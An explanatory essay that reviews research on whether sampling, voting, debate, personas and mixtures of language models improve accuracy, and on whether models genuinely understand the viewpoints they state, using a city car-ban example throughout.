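If five independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 68% of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet made this argument about juries in 1785. The argument fails if the judges share their errors, since five judges who are always wrong on the same questions are right 60% of the time as a group, the same as one judge. Voting can also lower accuracy. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five independent judges is right about 32% of the time.

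When one model writes several perspectives, their errors are closer to shared than independent. If it answers as an economist and then as a traffic engineer, both answers draw on the same training. They may repeat the same false claim from it, so their agreement would be little evidence that the claim is true.

### Sampling, voting and personas

The simplest method is to sample several answers and take a vote. A fair comparison with more elaborate methods, such as debate, requires roughly equal amounts of computing. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) made this comparison with 23 small open models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. Three copies of a model debating for three rounds write nine answers, so they compared each debate with a vote over nine independent answers.

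| Task | One answer | Vote over nine | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% | 81.9% |

Voting did as well as debate on three tasks and better on common-sense questions. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because each copy of the model had to process the others' responses.

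The personas in the last column were unusual characters, such as a "Zen master communicating in koans", and they made debates less accurate. To test whether their variety was the cause, the researchers built teams ranging from three nearly identical personas to three very different ones. Teams of nearly identical personas did worst, scoring 4 to 7 points lower on the three harder tasks than a debate without personas. More varied teams lost slightly less, so the drop seems to have come from playing a character rather than from the variety of characters.

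Even a relevant expert persona can make a model's answers less accurate. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert personas lowered scores on academic multiple-choice questions in all four subject areas, though they helped with some other tasks, including writing and extracting information from a text. Asking a model to answer as a traffic engineer can change how it approaches a question, but it can't supply traffic data that the model never learned.

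Personas may reduce accuracy less in larger models. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, the loss was smaller for more capable models, and persona teams of the largest one, Llama 4 Scout, even beat the vote by four points on academic questions and two on common-sense ones. That gain comes from a single model, and the researchers treat it as an anecdote.

### Debate between copies of a model

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found a larger advantage for voting over debate. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, then debated in one of nine formats. With a Qwen model, a single copy averaged 72.1% accuracy, the best debate format 73.8%, and a vote on the copies' first answers 76.9%. With a Llama model, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Debate used more computing than voting because it added further rounds after the first answers.

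Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They represent a model's belief as a tally for each possible answer, and assume that it adds one to the tally whenever another copy gives that answer. Suppose a copy starts with 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it would answer correctly 60% of the time. It then hears from an identical copy, which is right with probability 0.6. The tally for the right answer becomes 7 out of 11 if the other copy is right and stays at 6 out of 11 if it is wrong. On average, the new belief is

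$$0.6 \times \frac{7}{11} + 0.4 \times \frac{6}{11} = 0.6$$

The discussion moves individual copies up or down but leaves the average where it was. A process with this property is called a martingale.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that copies count one another's answers without evaluating the arguments. If correct arguments are more convincing than incorrect ones, debate can raise the average. Ferreira and colleagues' debates provide some evidence of this, since copies changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. But a vote over the same number of answers corrected at least as many errors.

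Debate does beat voting on some tasks. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o had to infer product details that the listings didn't state. With ten calls to the model for each method, debate scored 87.9% and voting 86.7%. But *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave each system the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require combining several facts. A single model matched or beat debate and four other multi-agent designs, unless it had trouble using a long text. Discussion can also make a group of models more confident in a wrong answer. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), groups of small models sometimes confidently agreed on false claims, and how the researchers connected the models made little difference.

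### Mixtures of different models

Models from different companies might seem more likely to make independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

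$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

The nine judges were right about 68% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on about one item in eleven.

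Other comparisons also found that models tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another, and more accurate models had more similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the average correlation between three models' forecasting errors was 0.77.

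Choosing models from different developers reduces the correlation, but the benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate of false agreement is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

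Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity. The false agreement they measured with that method was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, but with another method it was higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). A resident who checks ChatGPT's claim about traffic by asking Claude gets some reassurance, but a more accurate second source would help more than one that is merely different.

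Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a group fails on the same question. On 330 competition maths problems, the best of 67 models scored 83.6%. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, so no way of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. When 79 graduate-level science questions came with multiple-choice options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without the options, every model failed on 10 of the 79. Guessing from a short list probably hides some questions that none of the models can answer, and people usually ask chatbots contested questions without giving a list of options.

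Combining answers from different models can help when the models are about equally good. Chen found that a group of models with similar accuracy beat repeated answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points on one benchmark. When the models differed in quality, the weaker ones often outvoted the strongest. Voting among three models scored an average of 10 points below the best of the three on a hard benchmark and 2 points below on an easier mix of questions.

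A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the majority answer was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4%, so the vote missed an available correct answer on 14.1% of the questions. Chen tried having GPT-5-mini choose which model should answer each question, based on the question and a description of every model's strengths. It chose the best overall model every time, so the method was no more accurate than using that model alone.

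### Arguments inside a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out steps that can read like an argument between several people. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these models reason better because they simulate an exchange between different perspectives.

One study compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models on 8,262 problems, mostly in logic, maths and science. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four behaviours in the solutions: posing and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. After adjusting for length, R1's solutions were about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek V3's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. This shows only a correlation between conversational style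 and accuracy, since training a model to reason could produce both.

The researchers therefore intervened in a small model derived from R1. They found a pattern of internal activity that appears with words such as "Oh!" in conversation, and strengthened it while the model attempted 1,024 Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32, as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Weakening the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

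This is good evidence that the pattern affects accuracy, but weaker evidence that disagreement does. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its results more often, by about 5.8 extra checks per puzzle. Checking is especially useful in Countdown, where simple arithmetic shows whether an attempt has worked. When the researchers weakened the pattern, conflicts between perspectives fell by about 1.3 per solution, slightly more than they had risen when the pattern was strengthened. Yet accuracy fell by only 3 points, compared with the earlier rise of 28, which fits poorly with disagreement as the main cause. Separating the two explanations would require increasing disagreement while keeping the number of checks the same.

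A second experiment trained small models on worked solutions before they practised the puzzles. The solutions covered the same problems and had correct answers, but some were written as dialogues and others as monologues. After 40 steps of practice, a Qwen model trained on dialogues scored about 38%, and one trained on monologues scored 28%. After 150 steps, a Llama model scored 40% with dialogues and about 18% with monologues. The dialogues evidently helped these models learn, but a Qwen model trained on neither eventually caught up. Dialogues may also differ from monologues in how often they question and check a step.

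Even if disagreement does help, the perspectives in these solutions are approaches to a problem, such as those of a cautious checker and a trial-and-error solver. They are very different from the perspectives of a shopkeeper and a cyclist who want different things from the same street.

### Judging which perspective fits

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Imagining and building wise machines* why collecting perspectives may not be enough. They describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve, such as when values conflict or nobody can list the possible outcomes. People have many rules of thumb for such problems, but the rules contradict each other, as "look before you leap" contradicts "he who hesitates is lost". Wise people therefore also need metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage their own thinking.

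In one example, a leading cardiologist can't explain a patient's symptoms. She has the intellectual humility to recognise that she doesn't understand the case, so she asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history. She defers to him only after considering whether anything unusual about this patient limits the value of his advice. On this account, perspective-taking helps when it comes with both humility, which she needed in order to ask, and judgement about the case, which she needed to decide whether to follow his advice.

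On the car ban, a model might gather the views of an economist, an engineer and a shopkeeper. It would then have to recognise that the engineer can best predict where traffic would go, that the shopkeeper knows more about her deliveries, and that neither can settle whether the ban is fair. The Colombian law result fits this account well, because the group usually had the right answer but no good way of recognising it.

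Johnson and colleagues' article is an opinion piece with no new experiment. They support their claim that present models are weak at this kind of metacognition with other research, in which models invent answers instead of admitting ignorance and misjudge their own abilities or the strength of their evidence. They also cite some successes, such as models judging whether a step in an easier maths problem was correct. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), also describes conflicting results and points out that researchers use "metacognition" for quite different abilities. Johnson and colleagues' diagnosis is plausible, but nobody has shown that a model with more humility and better judgement of context would gain more from extra perspectives. One remedy they suggest is to have independently trained models cross-examine each other, but such models can also share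 errors.

### Questions without an answer key

Researchers could measure all these gains because they knew the right answers. They could also test whether nine attempts beat one at estimating how many shops lie inside the proposed zone, but not at deciding whether the ban is fair. Johnson and colleagues similarly distinguish well-structured tasks from problems in which people must coordinate partly incompatible standpoints. For the second kind, they suggest that human raters score the reasoning against criteria set in advance. Those scores could show whether a model considered the shopkeeper's interests, but people could still dispute the criteria.

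On a contested question, a vote can also discard viewpoints the reader wanted. If seven of ten answers favour the ban and three favour a fee for drivers, a vote returns only the ban. Kohli's data contain a mild version of this problem. A hundred people labelled each pair of sentences, and the most popular label counted as correct, so a model could be marked wrong for choosing a reading that 40 of them favoured. In a dispute about values, the answer ought to include a position with that much support. A resident who samples several answers about fairness should therefore keep the minority ones and ask what reasons people give for them.

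## Do these failures show that models do not understand the views they state?

A model might correctly state that a timber seller opposes a car ban because her customers need their vans, then predict that an exemption for deliveries will change her mind. The exemption wouldn't help her customers, because they collect the timber themselves. If a person made that mistake, we would think he hadn't understood her. Whether we should think the same of a model depends on what understanding a view involves, and on whether the mistake is evidence of the same thing in a model as in a person.

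### Four senses of understanding

"Understanding a view" can mean at least four things:

- Using its terms correctly. Someone who understands the liberty objection to the ban knows that it is about what a council may decide, not about parking.
- Drawing its consequences in new cases. A person with that objection would probably also oppose a rule that made cyclists wear helmets.
- Knowing what would count against it. Good sales figures from another city might reassure a shopkeeper who fears losing customers, but they shouldn't move someone who thinks the council has no business telling people how to travel.
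- Grasping what it is like to hold it, such as lying awake over a shop that may have to close.

Researchers can test the first three, but not the fourth, by asking a model questions and comparing its answers with those of people who hold the view. A model can describe lying awake, but so can a novelist who has never owned a shop, and no written answer would show whether the writer had any such experience. A lack of experience can still cause errors that researchers could detect, as when GPT-4 guessed how blindness shapes a person's opinion of immigration.

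### The argument from form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only to predict text can't learn what the text means. By form they mean the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, which are what people use expressions to do. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Training text contains the expressions without the intents, so on this argument no amount of text is enough to learn how the two pair up.

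"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a hypothetical octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns to predict the messages that two stranded English speakers send each other, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It can manage small talk. When the other speaker describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", but it can't suggest an improvement because it has never seen a coconut or a rope. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it can't help. Its earlier replies worked because she supplied their meaning herself. Readers of generated viewpoints may also supply the meaning themselves. For example, "Small traders fear for their livelihoods" seems insightful to someone who already knows a struggling trader.

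Bender and Koller sent the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Models have improved enormously since then, but it is hard to say what improvement would refute the argument. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate without seeing paired translations. They write that if these became as accurate as programs trained on paired texts, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If every success can be reinterpreted this way, the dispute is mostly about how to use the word "understand".

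The argument is also narrower than people often assume, because Bender and Koller limited it to systems trained only to predict text. They accepted that a learner might acquire some meaning from photographs, records of whether a conversation succeeded, or unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs. Asghari and Biały reply in *Triangles, Justice, and AI* that current models do learn from more than text prediction, since some train on images and almost all go through post-training. That is a good reply to the general argument, but the human ratings used in post-training may add little about other people's views, because a rater who prefers one paragraph about shopkeepers to another may never have asked a shopkeeper.

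Philosophers have also questioned the assumption that words get their meaning only through contact with things. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the octopus example is strongest if words can connect to the world only through causal links. But words might also connect to the world if the relations among them mirror the relations among things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports some evidence for this. A simple linear transformation can map a text model's representations of words onto a vision model's representations closely enough to find the matching visual concept. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the answer depends on the theory of meaning. Text alone doesn't provide meaning if meaning is only reference, the link between a word and an object.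 But a model could have some of it if meaning also includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way an expression presents its object.

This matters for contested questions because the important words often don't refer to physical objects. Much of what a resident means by calling the ban "unfair" depends on which other claims she would accept or reject, and people write such claims down. The timber merchant's objection depends more on physical facts, such as the length of a plank and the size of a bus.

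### Plausible wording in place of judgement

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe a model's answer as a random walk from each token to a likely next one. They list seven differences from human judgement: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and values. They use "epistemia" to mean a condition in which plausible wording replaces the evaluation of evidence, so that readers feel they know something though no one has judged whether it is true.

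In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the homepages of 2,302 news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard's experts on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets, but GPT-4o mini called 33% of the reliable ones unreliable. The models misjudged reliable right-leaning outlets more often than others. They explained their ratings with keywords such as "neutral tone" and "sensationalism". In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi describes a comparison with 50 people, who justified their ratings with outside facts and past experience.

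These results suggest that the models rated outlets partly by their tone. But a homepage shows an outlet's tone much better than it shows the outlet's record of correcting mistakes, so the models had little other information to use. The keywords are also weak evidence of how the models produced their ratings, since a model can generate a reason that played no part in its answer.

The theoretical claims are harder to accept. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that models do not internally distinguish true continuations from false ones and have no metacognition. However, in *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a small Llama model, and the classifiers distinguished ordinary true statements from false ones with 94% to 99% accuracy. Researchers have also trained models to predict their own accuracy. Such signals exist,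 although they can fail on unfamiliar questions. *Understanding Large Language Models* argues that a simple training objective, such as predicting the next word, doesn't rule out complex cognition in the resulting model.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate, so no test of the answers could count against it. Their argument is stronger as a warning to readers, who often can't tell from the text alone whether evidence supports a claim.

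### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers a testable sceptical argument. It first explains why exams work on people. People's misunderstandings are few and consistent, so a correct definition is good evidence that a person can use the concept. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define a haiku wrongly and also write faulty ones.

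In their notation, $f(x)$ is 1 if someone treats the text $x$ as a valid use of a concept and 0 otherwise, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. $F_h$ is the set of all interpretations that people have. A keystone, $S$, is a smallest set of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation will get entirely right:

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

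Some sets of questions are ones that a person can get entirely right only by understanding the concept being tested. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in such a set correctly but still interprets the concept incorrectly. This can happen only if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades.

The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had correctly defined. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme.

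| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the error rate, so that guessing on a yes-or-no question, which is wrong half the time, scores 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical blog post, halves all three rates, but the paper doubles only the first.

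The post's objection about people is more serious. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to any people. They relied instead on examples of errors that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. Some tasks also had debatable answers. For the psychological biases, for example, experts labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

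A second test relies less on comparison with humans. The researchers had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same models in a separate conversation which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself about a third of the time. A person with one mistaken idea of a slant rhyme would at least apply it consistently. However, a model that is consistent with itself can still be wrong. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 scored only 0.03 and 0.04, but R1 was no better overall than DeepSeek V3 at using concepts it had defined.

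### Has the gap closed in newer models?

Nobody appears to have rerun the Potemkin test on newer models, and the nearest evidence is mixed. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro problems set in a world with an altered physical law. The models did not pass the whole test in any of the 15 trials, though they passed parts of it in several. Typically, a model named the altered law correctly and then calculated with a relation from ordinary physics. The sample is small, and the developers have since replaced all three models.

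That mistake matters for explaining other people's views, which often requires reasoning from premises one doesn't share. A resident who believes the ban will keep ambulances out has good reason to oppose it. If a model reports her belief and then calls her opposition puzzling, it has gone back to its own premises, much as those models went back to ordinary physics.

Other work finds similar gaps on technical tasks. *How Far Are We?* (2026) tested models on a mathematical modelling contest and found that scores were highest for identifying and formulating the problem and fell steadily in the later stages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this kind of failure the knowing-doing gap. A model that describes an algorithm correctly but can't carry it out can, as the survey notes, pass the algorithm to another program to run, but no such program exists for working out what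 a shopkeeper would say.

Newer models are much better at using some concepts. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested open models on visual puzzles about simple ideas such as "above" and "below". Qwen3-32B solved about 13% of the "above" and "below" puzzles, while the newer, slightly smaller Qwen3.5-27B solved 66%. The weakness that Mancoridis and colleagues found in 2025 may have shrunk too, but visual puzzles don't show how well a model applies a moral argument.

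### When a failure is not a lack of understanding

People can fail at things they understand, as when a tired speaker makes grammatical mistakes in a language she knows. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", usually because they receive words as tokens rather than letters.

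The distinction between competence and performance could excuse any failure, so anyone who invokes it needs independent evidence that the model has the competence. The best evidence is that performance recovers once the obstacle is removed. Llama's predictions about the mouldy Pringles improved after a reminder of what Mary knew, so the failure was probably partly one of performance. GPT-4o could recognise its own bad rhymes, which also shows that it had some grasp of rhyme. But a reader who receives a wrong account of the shopkeeper's view is still misinformed, even if the model was capable of giving a correct one.

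### Applying a theory of justice to triangles

Asghari and Biały tested whether models can apply a political theory to a new case. They described a world of sentient shapes that don't choose how many angles they have, where shapes with fewer angles can join the Highest Council more easily. They asked seven models what John Rawls or Robert Nozick would require for this world to be just. Rawls held that inequalities are acceptable only if there is fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities benefit the worst off most. Nozick held that any inequality is just if people acquired and transferred their holdings without violating anyone's rights.

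The researchers graded the answers as they would a student's essay. All seven models recalled Rawls's theory correctly, and five applied it correctly. Four recalled Nozick's correctly and four applied it correctly, but not the same four. Llama 3.3 70B recalled Nozick's ideas but misapplied them, which is the potemkin pattern. Gemma 2 27B recalled them poorly but applied them well, which is hard to explain if the model was only repeating a textbook. Only QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model, reflected on its answer. It first proposed compensating shapes with many angles, then considered whether Rawls would allow the triangles' advantage if the council's decisions helped the other shapes.

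This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. The researchers graded the answers themselves, and they acknowledge that a conversational style can make an answer seem more thoughtful. Their grading could also be generous. For example, they gave Llama 3.1 8B credit for applying Rawls even though it treated the shapes with fewer angles as the disadvantaged ones. The case is also less new than it looks, because discussions of Rawls often cover unearned natural advantages, and a model could adapt them by replacing talents with angles.

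A harder test would be to change one fact and check whether the model's answer changes too. If shapes chose their own number of angles, Rawls's objection to the council should weaken. If the triangles had seized the council by force, Nozick should object even though he accepts inequality. A model that made both changes correctly would show that it understood which facts matter to each theory.

### What changes inside a model that adopts a view

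Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether a persona prompt changes how a model relates ideas to one another or only its choice of words. They told each of eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican, then recorded its internal representations of thousands of words.

They used pairs of opposites to build 33 axes, such as one running from bad to good. The cosine between two axes shows how the model relates them. A cosine of 1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. These are some results for Llama 3.1 8B.

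| Ideas compared | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| "Liberal" and "good" | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| "Collective" and "strong" | 0.35 | close to 0 |
| "Hard" and "good" | −0.02 | 0.29 |

The changes also affected the model's judgements, so a persona changes much more than the final wording. When the researchers pushed the model's internal activity along one axis, its ratings on other axes moved too, and each persona's own cosines predicted these shifts better than the other persona's did. The truth classifiers also gave different results under different personas. They stayed accurate on ordinary facts, with one exception, but under the conservative persona they classed as untrue most of the disputed factual claims that liberals tend to endorse.

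To see whether the changes matched real partisan differences, Kozlowski and colleagues trained simpler word models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the two personas had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between these word models. But the simpler models learn only which words appear near one another, so we would expect this match from a system that had learned the patterns of partisan text very well. Bender and Koller could accept the result without changing their argument. Campaign emails are also a poor guide to ordinary voters, and a model that reproduces them faithfully may caricature the people who vote for that party.

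### What machine-checked proofs imply

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics and computer science, with proofs that a computer checked step by step. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the systems can't have copied them. In mathematics, models can now reliably get from old text to new truths, which the claim that they "only recombine text" was supposed to rule out. Their proofs do recombine familiar symbols, but only in the trivial sense that every proof does.

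The proofs come from a domain where a program catches the errors. Suppose each independent attempt has a 1% chance of producing a valid proof. Someone who reads one attempt has a 99% chance of reading a bad proof, but a system that can make 500 attempts and use a checker to discard the bad ones has a 99% chance of finding at least one valid proof. A checker can also supply a training signal, much like the unit tests that Bender and Koller allowed as an exception. The proofs therefore don't contradict their argument about learning from text alone.

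A report of someone's view can rarely be checked this way. If a model writes 500 accounts of why shopkeepers oppose the ban, no program can pick out the faithful ones. Raters can pick the most convincing one, but they may favor the familiar worry about lost customers over the less familiar problem of the plank on the bus. Even in mathematics, the checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, and a person still has to confirm that this statement expresses the intended problem. Checking a viewpoint consists mostly of that last step, since a person has to judge whether the account expresses what the shopkeepers think.

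Developers could build a slower checker by asking people who hold the view. Shopkeepers could judge accounts of their position, predict their own reactions to new cases such as a delivery exemption, and say what would change their minds. A model trained and tested on those answers would get some of the correction that proof systems get, although shopkeepers disagree with one another and their answers would go out of date. Until such a checker exists, success at proofs is good evidence that models can reason from stated premises but poor evidence that they have the right premises for a particular person.
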